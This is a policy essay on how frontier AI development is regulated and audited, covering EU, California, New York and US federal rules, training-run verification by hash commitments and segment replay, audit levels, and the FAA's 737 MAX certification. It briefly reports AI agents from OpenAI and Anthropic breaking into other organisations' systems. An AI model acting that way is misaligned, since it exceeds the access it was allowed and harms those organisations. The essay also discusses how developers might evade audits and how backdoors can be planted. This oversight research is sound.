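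The Office soon began using these powers. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

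The EU AI Office then questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer in which their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the Office acted because it found that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. Legal experts disagreed about whether the Act covered the incidents. In November the Commission asked for more information, including how the companies had changed their risk assessments and whether newer models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

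These requests show that the Office can get information companies have not volunteered, but checking the answers is harder. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, supported by researchers and members of the European Parliament, warned that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. The groups urged the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computation and evaluation results.

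That would take more people. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the letter, for at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. More staff may not be enough, because judging an evaluation takes some of the same experience as running one.

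### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

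The framework must describe how the company approaches subjects including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessments, security, and risks from its internal use of models. The company must review it every year and publish its reasons for any material change. With each new model it must publish a summary of its risk assessment. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

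SB 53 lets each company decide what to commit to in its framework, then makes those commitments binding. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This gives companies a reason to keep their commitments, but also to write ones that are hard to break. A company that sets a measurable threshold takes on more legal risk than one that only promises to take capabilities seriously.

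The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. If a company said it had not crossed a threshold like Anthropic's for AI research, and outside experts disagreed, the exemption would probably protect the company. The exemption is fair to honest companies, but because of it the law seldom applies to decisions that depend on judgement.

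New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its requirements are similar to California's, but developers have only 72 hours to report an incident and face penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers.

The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter. It would have barred a company from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required records of safety tests detailed enough for third parties to replicate the testing procedure. Hochul and the legislators then agreed on amendments that replaced most of the text with wording close to California's.

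A replication rule would have given inspectors much more information than a summary. It would not have shown whether a test was good, since a third party who repeats a poor test will get the same low score. But the third party could then try a better prompt, which is impossible if the developer keeps no record of the original.

### The White House Accord

The federal government has chosen a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord that commits the companies to internal controls, monitoring, outside audits and board oversight. The Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the accord was described as "morally binding". Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summarizes some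 of its terms as "police yourselves".

The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to some with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim for an independent board committee to meet and review its compliance.

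Each company will write its own standards, and will hire the auditor who might check them a month before the standards are due. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the purpose of the controls is "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That result is worth having, and it is more specific than most of the promises in safety frameworks. But the companies have not agreed on how to measure it, and Stan notes that the auditors have no set date to finish.

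Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out a further gap by asking who will audit the AI auditors. Desai runs Schellman, which sells audits, and so has a commercial interest in rules that favour accredited firms. The question is still a good one, because a company that can choose any auditor and any standard can choose a lenient combination.

Congress has not required any of this. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the three main proposals in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, but none is law.

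### ISO/IEC 42001 and the European standards

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work. The organisation must adopt a policy, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, and choose controls. It must record why it included or left out each control on a standard list. It must also audit itself and have senior managers review the results.

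An accredited firm can check all this and issue a certificate, as Schellman did for Anthropic in January 2025. The certificate shows that a company has a system for noticing and correcting problems, but not that any particular model is safe. A certified company could still train a model on leaked test questions if its controls did not include a search for them.

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are still drafting standards for the AI Act, mainly for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and not for general-purpose models. A company that follows an approved standard will be legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains. For general-purpose models, the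 Code of Practice serves in place of a standard until one exists.

Developers' safety frameworks cite outside standards mostly for security. Google's framework uses security levels from a RAND report on protecting model weights, which the Code also lists as relevant guidance. Security engineers have spent decades turning their practice into lists of controls. Nobody has an equivalent list for eliciting a model's abilities or training it to behave well, so developers describe their own methods. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the company incorporates national and international standards, but a company can do that by citing ISO/IEC 42001 without changing how it tests a model.

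### How the duties compare

The main duties meet the four conditions for enforcement unevenly.

| Duty | What it demands | States what complies | Outsider can observe it | Traceable | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Annex XI | Document | Partly | On request | Yes | Fine |
| Code of Practice, documentation form | Document | Yes | On request | Yes | Through the Act |
| Code of Practice, safety framework | Plan | Partly | Partly | Yes | Through the Act |
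| Code of Practice, evaluations | Process | Weakly | Partly, from samples | Yes | Through the Act |
| SB 53, framework | Plan | Partly | Publication, but seldom whether the company follows it | Yes | Up to $1 million |
| SB 53, incident reports | Document | Yes | Only if the incident comes to light | Yes | Up to $1 million |
| RAISE Act (from 2027) | Plan and documents | Partly | As for SB 53 | Yes | Up to $3 million |
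| White House Accord | Plan and process | Dates, but not content | Partly | Yes | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Process | Yes | Yes, by a certifying auditor | Yes | Loss of certificate |

None of these duties sets an outcome for a model. The Code comes closest, since it lets a company proceed only if the systemic risks are acceptable, but the company defines what is acceptable. The clause dropped from New York's bill would have set an outcome, although a court would have had to decide what made a risk unreasonable.

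Traceability is the easiest condition to meet, because only a few companies train such models and they are well known. The clearest requirements mostly concern documents and management systems, while the least precise are those that require good work, such as the Code's duty to run state-of-the-art evaluations.

### A documentation file for Marin 32B

Marin 32B is a useful test case for how much a documentation duty can catch because its team disclosed two lapses, the leaked test questions and the switched-off limit on updates.

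The real Marin project would not have to fill in the form. The Act exempts openly licensed models that publish their weights and certain other details, unless they carry systemic risk. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per weight per token. For 32 billion weights and about 6.4 trillion tokens, that gives

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (6.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴

which is about an eighth of the 10²⁵ threshold. So suppose instead that a company trained the same model in the same way and sold access to it in Europe. Its staff fill in the form honestly at the end of the run, before anyone has asked why the model did badly on GSM8K.

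| Field on the form | Recommended length | What an honest entry would contain | Would it reveal a lapse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model architecture | 20 words | A transformer, the standard design for language models | No |
| Training process | 400 words | The main phase, the change of design at step 80,000, the limit on large updates, the final phase | No. The limit would appear as a safeguard in use |
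| Decision rationale | 200 words | The team rescaled queries and keys because other remedies for loss spikes had failed | No |
| Data curation | 300 words | The software leaves out the file of GSM8K questions | No. The entry would be false |
| Measures to detect unsuitable data | 400 words | Any filters for illegal content or personal data, and perhaps the exclusion of test questions | No |

The entry on data curation is the most troubling. The team believed it had left the test questions out, so even a complete file would include a sincere but false statement that the model had not trained on them.

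The form has no field for test questions in the training data. Annex XI does mention measures to detect "the unsuitability of data sources", which a careful provider might take to include test data. The form's examples are illegal content, child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images and personal data. These are more serious than maths test questions in the training data, but training on safety test questions could make a model look better behaved than it is.

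If the model had carried systemic risk, the file would also have included evaluation results, and a reader might have noticed the strangely low GSM8K score. But leaked questions usually raise a score, in which case a reader would see nothing wrong.

The switched-off safeguard would be easier to find, though not from the form. The AI Office can request additional information it needs for its work, which could include the logs that showed the lapse. But nothing on the form would prompt an inspector to ask for them.

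If staff filled in the form after the team had understood both faults, they could report them, but the form would not require it. The Code requires a changelog (a list of what changed and why) for safety frameworks and Model Reports, but not for the training run, where an unexplained change may matter just as much.

Two extra fields would have revealed both lapses. One would give the result of a search for test questions in the exact files that the run read. The other would list every setting that changed during the run, with the step and the reason. Software would have to produce that list from the logs, because no person would have listed an accidental change.

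### Better practice or better paperwork

One view is that documentation duties improve the work itself. A legal duty gives a lab a reason to write down why it trusted one experiment over another, which it has little commercial reason to do. Someone who has to explain a choice may discover that there was no good reason for it, or that two colleagues had different reasons. Outsiders can also criticise what a company has written down, as METR did with Anthropic's survey of its staff.

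The Code's requirement that developers estimate when a model will exceed the next risk tier may be the best example. A regulator could later compare each estimate with what happened, and after several years could see which companies forecast their own models well.

The opposing view is that these duties reward companies that are good at paperwork. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the Code names the stages at which providers owe disclosure but lets them decide what is relevant. Many judgements then pass as technical facts. In testing GPT-6 Astra, for example, OpenAI counted a refusal as a success so a model that declined a dangerous task would not look incapable of it. OpenAI was choosing which error to risk, but its system card does not distinguish this choice from a technical detail.

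The example is weaker than it looks because OpenAI disclosed the choice, and the Code already requires a Model Report to explain how evaluations were scored. But Martino Lena is right that readers can find such choices only if they already know where to look. A company can also write a lot without explaining why it stopped testing when it did.

Competition may have the same effect. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor argues that without rules, auditors who do the work properly risk losing business to those who don't. Similarly, a company that writes frankly about its doubts may look less safe than a rival that writes a more polished account. Language models make polished accounts easy to produce, since they can generate 200 plausible words on the reasons for any decision, whether or not those were the actual reasons.

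It is too early to tell from experience whether these documents improve developers' practice or just add paperwork, because the AI Office did not send its first formal requests until August 2026. The Marin exercise suggests that the documentation form is just paperwork, since a provider can complete it honestly without anyone checking the training run. There is a stronger case that the Model Report improves practice, because it includes raw samples from the tests and is tied to forecasts that can turn out wrong. It is also more useful to a regulator, because evidence from outside the report can contradict it.

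Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points in a model's life cycle where developers have to make judgement calls, and require each provider to record what it decided at each point. Providers would remain free to decide as they liked. The Office could then see which entries were empty and compare how different companies had handled the same choice. This would improve on the present form for choices such as when to stop testing or how to score a refusal. It would not have helped with Marin's safeguard, because nobody had decided to switch it off.

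## What can an outside auditor check?

Honest staff can write a false document, as the Marin example shows, so someone outside the company has to compare the documents with what happened. Training is unusually well suited to this because it is a computation, and an auditor can repeat part of it. The judgement behind the computation is harder to check, and an auditor mostly has to learn about it by talking to people.

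### Repeating part of a training run

The simplest check would be to retrain the whole model from the developer's records and compare the results. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) explains why this is unworkable. Retraining would cost as much as the original run, the developer would not want to reveal its data and weights, and the results would not match exactly. A dishonest developer might also invent a training history that ends at the right weights. Shavit therefore proposed repeating only small parts of the run, building on a 2021 method by Jia and colleagues for proving who trained a model.

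The scheme relies on hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that software calculates from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same one. A developer can therefore hand over a hash without revealing the file, and cannot swap the file later. A check would go like this:

1. Before training, the developer gives the auditor hashes of its settings, its data and the order in which the model will read the data.
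2. During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals, which divide the run into segments, and records a hash of each.
3. After the developer has handed over all the hashes, the auditor picks segments at random.
4. For each one, the auditor loads the checkpoint at the start, repeats the training steps on the recorded data, and compares the resulting weights with the next checkpoint.

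Shavit suggested protecting trade secrets by doing the last step on a cluster of chips that both sides trust, with no outside connection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a similar arrangement and concludes that it could verify practically every property of a training run, including the network design, the settings and the data.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tested several of these checks, mainly on a model with 124 million weights. A developer who can freely choose the data order might arrange or invent data that leads to weights it has already chosen. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues calculated the random seed from hashes of the data, then used the seed to set both the starting weights and the data order. Changing a single document produces a completely different order, which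 makes this kind of cheating difficult.

Choi and colleagues also found a test that takes less computation and does not repeat any training. Just after a model has trained on a passage, it predicts that passage unusually well, and the effect then fades. An auditor can look for this effect in each checkpoint, using the data that the developer says the model had just read. Running these tests on 1 per cent of the data takes about 1.3 per cent as much computation as the training run. They can reveal that a developer skipped data it claimed to use. Detecting data that the developer never mentioned requires repeating the training segment, because an auditor running these tests would not know what to look for.

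### How many segments to check

If a share s of the segments is false and the auditor checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − s)^k

If 1 per cent of segments are false, an auditor who checks 100 has about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^100) of finding at least one. Checking 300 raises the chance to about 95 per cent.

| Segments checked | 0.1% false | 1% false | 10% false |
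|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |

The formula does not include the length of the run. In a run of 10,000 segments, 300 checks would take about 3 per cent of the original computation. But if only one segment is false, the auditor has a 3 per cent chance of finding it. Random checks will therefore usually catch a developer who faked or altered much of a run, but usually miss one who altered very little.

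A few documents can plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their methods would miss one. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) narrows this gap. Its software takes a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update, designed to reveal changes to even a few weights. It also replays about 1 per cent of updates in full. On models of up to 2 billion weights, the software lengthened training by at most 19 per cent. It caught undeclared data with near certainty in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model.

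However, the tests spread the undeclared data evenly through the run, which gave the random checks many chances to find it. The faster version also relies on a program that runs on the developer's own computers, and Liu and Sharma assume the developer cannot forge that program's behaviour. An auditor might not want to rely on this assumption if the developer has excellent security engineers.

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tested the formula on models of up to 500,000 weights, and the results roughly matched it. They point out that if an auditor reveals the chosen segments during training, a developer who has seen the last choice can fake the rest of the run without being caught. The auditor should therefore choose only after the developer has committed to the whole run. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a design for checking outsourced training, has the developer seal its records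 before a public source of random numbers picks the segments, although the tested version generated the numbers locally.

### Why the auditor has to accept a near match

An honest auditor who repeats a segment will usually end up with slightly different weights, because different chips add numbers in different orders and round them differently. The auditor therefore needs a tolerance. Nguyen and colleagues measure the mismatch as

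e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖

Here w is the set of weights at the start of the segment, w′ is the set the developer recorded at the end, and ŵ is the set the auditor got. The double bars mean the distance between two sets of weights. If the auditor's weights match the developer's exactly, e = 0. A developer who skipped the segment and recorded the starting weights again would get e = 1.

Nguyen and colleagues set the tolerance at ten times the largest error they saw when repeating segments of their own honest run. For one type of image model, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. In one test, the simulated cheat computed 35 of a segment's 50 steps and faked the rest. The segment passed because its error was 0.58 and the tolerance was 0.65. A tighter tolerance would have caught it but would also have rejected more honest runs.

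*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gets a sharper limit by comparing gradients instead of weights and measuring how much honest runs differ across ten GPUs. With fixed training settings, the method wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5 per cent of honest segments, and none of the attacks tried against it succeeded. It added 14.3 per cent to the computation. It was designed for customers who pay another company to adapt an existing model, a much smaller job than a frontier run.

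The alternative is to remove the differences. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, trained a model of 1.6 billion weights with software that adds numbers in the same order on every type of chip it supports. Anyone can repeat any step on an ordinary machine, including a recent Apple computer, and get exactly the same numbers. The comparison needs no tolerance, so repeating a step will reveal even a tiny alteration to it. Donaghy and colleagues work for Gensyn, which makes the software, and they hope that many volunteers will each check a few steps and together cover the run.

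Open-1B's training ran about five times slower than it would have with well-optimised conventional software. Partly for that reason, Open-1B was trained on about a tenth as much text as a comparable open model, and it does worse on tests. *Verde* (2025), which introduced the software used to train Open-1B, reported a slowdown of only about 60 per cent for a model of similar size on a single chip. The fivefold figure is probably the better guide to a large run because it comes from short speed tests of Open-1B's own training set-up on 48 chips.

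No frontier lab would accept a fivefold slowdown, but an audit might not require one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model on "fully deterministic" infrastructure. Such a run gives the same result each time on the same kind of hardware, so an auditor with access to Google's chips could repeat it and check for an exact match.

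### What a successful check proves

When enough segments match, an auditor can be confident that the declared steps, applied to the declared data, produced these weights. This would have helped with one of Marin's lapses, where GSM8K test questions were in the training data but its documentation would have mistakenly, in good faith, listed them as excluded. If Marin had committed to hashes of the files the run actually read, an auditor could have searched those files and found the questions. If it had instead committed to the data it meant to use, the rerun segments that contained the questions would not have matched.

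Rerunning segments of training is a weaker check on the safeguard that Marin accidentally switched off, a limit on the size of updates. If the declared settings had wrongly listed the limit as on throughout, a rerun would have differed from the original only where the limit would have cut back an update. If the record had correctly shown the limit going off, every segment would have matched.

Replaying a run also does not test whether its steps were wise. In the abandoned SmolLM3 run, both chips in each pair started with the same random seed, which damaged the model. An auditor who repeated those steps would have reproduced the fault and passed the run. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not verify how a scientist came up with the plan for a run.

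It also does not reveal runs that the developer never declared. A developer could train five versions, discard four and submit records only for the fifth, and the discarded ones might contain the best evidence of what went wrong. Shavit proposes having the chips log small portions of the weights in their memory at random moments. Inspectors would then visit a sample of the chips, and the developer would have to produce a matching training record for every logged portion.

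Shavit estimated that, with ten million specialised chips in the world, about 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, would have a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of 10²⁵ operations within a month of its completion. That is fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. But many existing chips lack the security features the inspection scheme needs, and small experiments such as ablations would go undetected.

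Two further limits matter for current frontier models. Choi and colleagues' protocol does not cover reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its own training data, so the developer cannot commit to the data in advance. The largest models in these experiments had about 2 billion weights, compared with 535 billion for Marin's latest. There is no obvious reason the method would fail at that size, but nobody has published a demonstration.

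### Four levels of audit

Even well-checked records don't show why people did what they did. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes audits that cover the whole company, including its staff and how they make decisions. It warns against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor correctly judges one model and wrongly concludes that the company is safe. For instance, the company may be running a riskier version internally, or may have changed the filters around the model since the audit.

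They propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, according to how much confidence an audit can give.

| Level | Length | What auditors see | Whom they interview | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, and some internal documents | Key staff, about governance and reporting lines | Possible now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Samples of training and testing logs, and records of decisions | Staff in safety, security, policy and product teams | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
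| AAL-3, high | Years | All models, training data, and verified records of training | Anyone relevant | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs and checks on the hardware itself | Staff, at short notice | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. These are small sums for companies that spend billions on chips. The top two levels were not yet feasible, partly because nobody had built the tools they require. AAL-3 would need something like the training checks described above, working at full scale.

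An AAL-1 audit, as its proponents acknowledge, cannot detect abilities that emerge only under sophisticated elicitation, or gaps between a company's documented procedures and what its staff do. Most of the unwritten practice in safety testing falls into one of these categories. At AAL-2, auditors would repeat a sample of the company's tests and run many of their own, which would give them some chance of noticing that a low score came from a clumsy tester.

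Interviews at AAL-2 are meant to show how staff actually make decisions. An auditor could ask two people separately why the team stopped testing when it did, and compare their answers. People will often explain in conversation what they would not put in a report, and a good interviewer can ask whether anyone objected. But interviewees cannot report what they have not noticed. An interviewer at Origin, the laboratory that built the first TEA laser, would not have learned that the length of the lead mattered. Interviewees may also rehearse, or give the answer they know the company needs. METR suspected a milder version of this problem in Anthropic's staff survey, because its introduction told staff how the company would use their answers.

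Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". If audit standards are too rigid, companies will learn to satisfy a checklist that lags behind the models, and if they are too loose, companies will shop around for a lenient auditor. They suggest keeping the goals fixed while letting the methods change, with an independent body that inspects the auditors' work. That seems right, but its inspectors would still have to recognise a good audit, which takes much the same skill as doing one.

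### What outside reviewers have been shown

Brundage and colleagues report that at the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access an ordinary customer has. Contracts were mostly confidential, and companies sometimes used evaluators without naming them. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits.

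METR saw much more in 2026, during its 11-week investigation at Anthropic. The investigation was closer in length to an AAL-2 audit, but it covered a single question. Auditors normally examine confidential material on the public's behalf. Because Anthropic redacted much of METR's best evidence, readers have to rely on METR's competence and independence instead of Anthropic's.

Technology may eventually reduce the need for redaction. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have tried software from the non-profit OpenMined that lets an evaluator test a model on secure chips without either side seeing the other's secrets. So far they have used it only on small systems that are not in production.

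### Evaluators inside companies

In 1971, British physicists learned to build the TEA laser by visiting people who had one, and they often needed more than one visit. An evaluator who works inside a lab for months could learn its craft in the same way. They would see unfinished tests and hear arguments that are never written up. They would also learn what a normal week looks like, and it is hard to notice an abnormal one without knowing that.

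The idea gained ground quickly in September 2026, when leaders of several frontier companies called for it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that companies committed to giving outsiders "employee-like access" to their training, testing and deployment. Apollo tests models for deception and would be a natural candidate for the work, so it has an interest in the idea. It nonetheless warns that the promise could achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings don't influence decisions. It proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's specific safety claims, which would at least make a negative finding hard to ignore.

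More than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It asks that evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest, that frontier companies not own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and that no payment depend on what they find. The letter also asks companies to admit several evaluation organisations and let them say publicly where they disagree. This would be particularly useful for judgements that nobody can reduce to a rule, because disagreement among experts is some of the best evidence of how uncertain those judgements are.

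A company can end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient. According to Transformer, the draft SAFE AI Act in Congress would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies, with a legal right to stay. But the bill has only one Republican backer so far, and the government would have to find people able to do the job. The AI Office in Brussels began enforcing the EU's rules with an evaluation unit of 36.

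Some legislators are considering independent evaluation without a permanent presence. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) describes a provision, passed by the state Senate, that would require independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The House version of the bill omits it, and the provision will lapse unless both chambers agree by 5 January 2027. According to LAist's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

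### Whistleblowers

Employees already have the access that evaluators are asking for. They know which tests the team rushed, which runs it abandoned and whether the reasons in a report match the ones people gave at the time. A worried employee may be an outsider's only source on practices that nobody wrote down.

California's SB 53 protects employees who work on catastrophic risk from retaliation if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. Brundage and colleagues propose adding protected channels to auditors and, at the highest assurance level, bounties for disclosing theft or computing power that the company has not accounted for. A bounty suits that kind of secret because an auditor can check whether a hidden training run exists.

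Whistleblowing works much less well for matters of judgement. An employee may think a colleague's testing was half-hearted, but this is not obviously a danger to the public or a breach of anything, and other colleagues may honestly disagree. The employee risks a career to report something nobody can prove. Whistleblowing also depends on somebody being worried, and a team that shares a bad habit may not worry about it. Whistleblowers are therefore most useful for telling an auditor where to look. An auditor who knows that a team stopped a test early can ask for the logs and run the test again for longer.

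### Expertise and independence

Most people who can tell a good test from a clumsy one learned how by working at a frontier lab. Brundage and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, both used to work at OpenAI. Many such experts own shares in the companies they would audit or have friends there, and some may hope to go back. An auditor with none of these ties is more likely to be impartial but may not know what to ask.

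An auditor's need for expertise hardly conflicts with its need for independence when it is checking records. The auditor can repeat a segment of training and see whether the weights match within the tolerance. This takes chips, access and competent engineers, and a government laboratory could do it without hiring anyone from a frontier company. The conflict arises when an auditor has to judge whether the testers tried hard enough.

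The usual safeguards for auditor independence work less well here than they might elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period for people moving between a lab and an auditor, in either direction. But labs replace their models every few months, so someone who has been out for a year may have lost the practical knowledge they would be hired for. Auditors in other fields often avoid earning more than 10 or 15 per cent of their fees from one client, which is hard when there are so few frontier developers. And an auditor that a company can decline to rehire has a reason to go easy on it, even if no payment depends on the result. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent research into other ways of paying auditors, with progress by the end of 2026.

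Their most practical suggestion is to divide the work. The lead auditor would own no shares in the company and would sign the findings. Recent lab employees could join as subcontractors with a narrow technical task, and would declare any shares they hold. They acknowledge that the lead auditor might end up merely signing off on a subcontractor's work. A lead auditor who cannot tell whether a test was competent has to take the subcontractor's word for it. Having two subcontractors from different labs review the same logs separately would help, since they are unlikely to have the same loyalties.

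Independence from the labs may not be enough to win public trust. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long been concerned about AI risk. Having a view about AI risk does not make an evaluator's tests wrong, and people who had never thought about the subject would be poor evaluators. But critics who distrust the movement will find it easier to dismiss a judgement they cannot check than a set of weights that anyone with the right chips can reproduce.

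## Have process standards governed skilled judgement in other industries?

An auditor who cannot tell a competent test from a clumsy one must rely on someone who can. Regulators of aircraft, medicines, nuclear weapons and power stations have had this problem for decades. Some deputise the companies' own engineers, some forbid changes to a process that works, and some station their own staff inside the plant.

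### Aviation: vouching for the engineers

Before a new airliner can carry passengers in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify that its design meets a long list of written rules. To test an engine against the rule on bird strikes, engineers run it at high speed and fire dead birds into it from a cannon.

In the test, the bird has to strike where it will do the most damage, and experts disagree about where that is and how fast the bird should be going. The FAA chose 200 knots, roughly the speed of an airliner taking off or landing. Some critics want 250, the speed limit at low altitude. The FAA replies that a faster bird would put less stress on the blade, but an airline pilots' association doubts this. Certifying an aircraft involves a vast number of such choices.

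Downer's *Watching the Watchmaker* (2009), which became the journal article *Trust and technology*, argues that the FAA cannot make these judgements itself because its staff lack the tacit knowledge of people who build aircraft. Since the 1920s, Congress has allowed it to deputise some of those people, usually engineers with 15 to 20 years' experience who hold senior technical jobs at the manufacturer. The manufacturer pays them, and they check its tests and calculations on the FAA's behalf.

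The FAA was supposed to keep the important decisions, such as designing the tests, but it delegated many of them as aircraft became more complex. A 1989 review found that FAA staff did not know the Boeing 747-400's flight management system well enough to contribute to the test requirements or to verify that it complied. The FAA had about three deputies for each certification employee in 1980 and eleven in 1992. By 1993, according to congressional auditors, the deputies were doing 90 to 95 per cent of the work.

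Downer thinks the FAA still does something useful by judging the people who judge the aircraft, which he calls second-order regulation. Its staff talk to engineers constantly and learn who is careful, who is honest and which designs make colleagues nervous. Judging engineers takes less skill than designing a wing, much as a good editor can tell which of two physicists to trust without being able to do the physics. A regulator at Britain's Ministry of Defence described the same method, saying that some parts of an organisation did excellent work and others "you wouldn't trust to program a fruit machine".

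The deputies work for the company they are checking, which is an obvious conflict of interest. Several official reviews dismissed this concern because a manufacturer has strong reasons to avoid crashes. In the 1970s and 1980s, for example, a series of accidents ruined the reputation of the DC-10, and its maker eventually had to merge with Boeing. Downer finds this argument credible but incomplete. Manufacturers also stake the company on getting a new model to market, and an engineer who helped build a system is unlikely to be its most impartial judge. He defends the arrangement mainly because nobody has a better one, since a government agency with the same expertise would have to duplicate Boeing.

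### What the Boeing 737 MAX inquiries found

For a long time the safety record supported the FAA. Only one passenger died in an accident on a U.S. airline between 2010 and 2018, while the airlines operated more than 10 million flights a year. Then two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. Boeing had given the MAX larger engines, which made it less stable in some conditions, and MCAS compensated by pushing the nose down automatically. It relied on one sensor at a time to measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. Boeing had not told most pilots that the system existed.

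*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how much of the aircraft's certification work the FAA delegated to Boeing. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. In an internal Boeing survey that month, 39 per cent of the employees who acted for the FAA reported "undue pressure".

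In 2016, one of these deputies raised concerns inside Boeing about the effect of a faulty sensor on MCAS and about the system activating repeatedly. Both problems were central to the crashes. The deputy did not tell the FAA, and no rule required it. Boeing also did not have to disclose test data showing that one of its own pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator. The pilot considered that delay catastrophic, and federal guidance assumes a response within four seconds.

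The deputy's warning is important for Downer's argument because the FAA's method depends on hearing such doubts in conversation. An experienced engineer had the tacit knowledge and had even put it into words, but the warning stayed inside the company.

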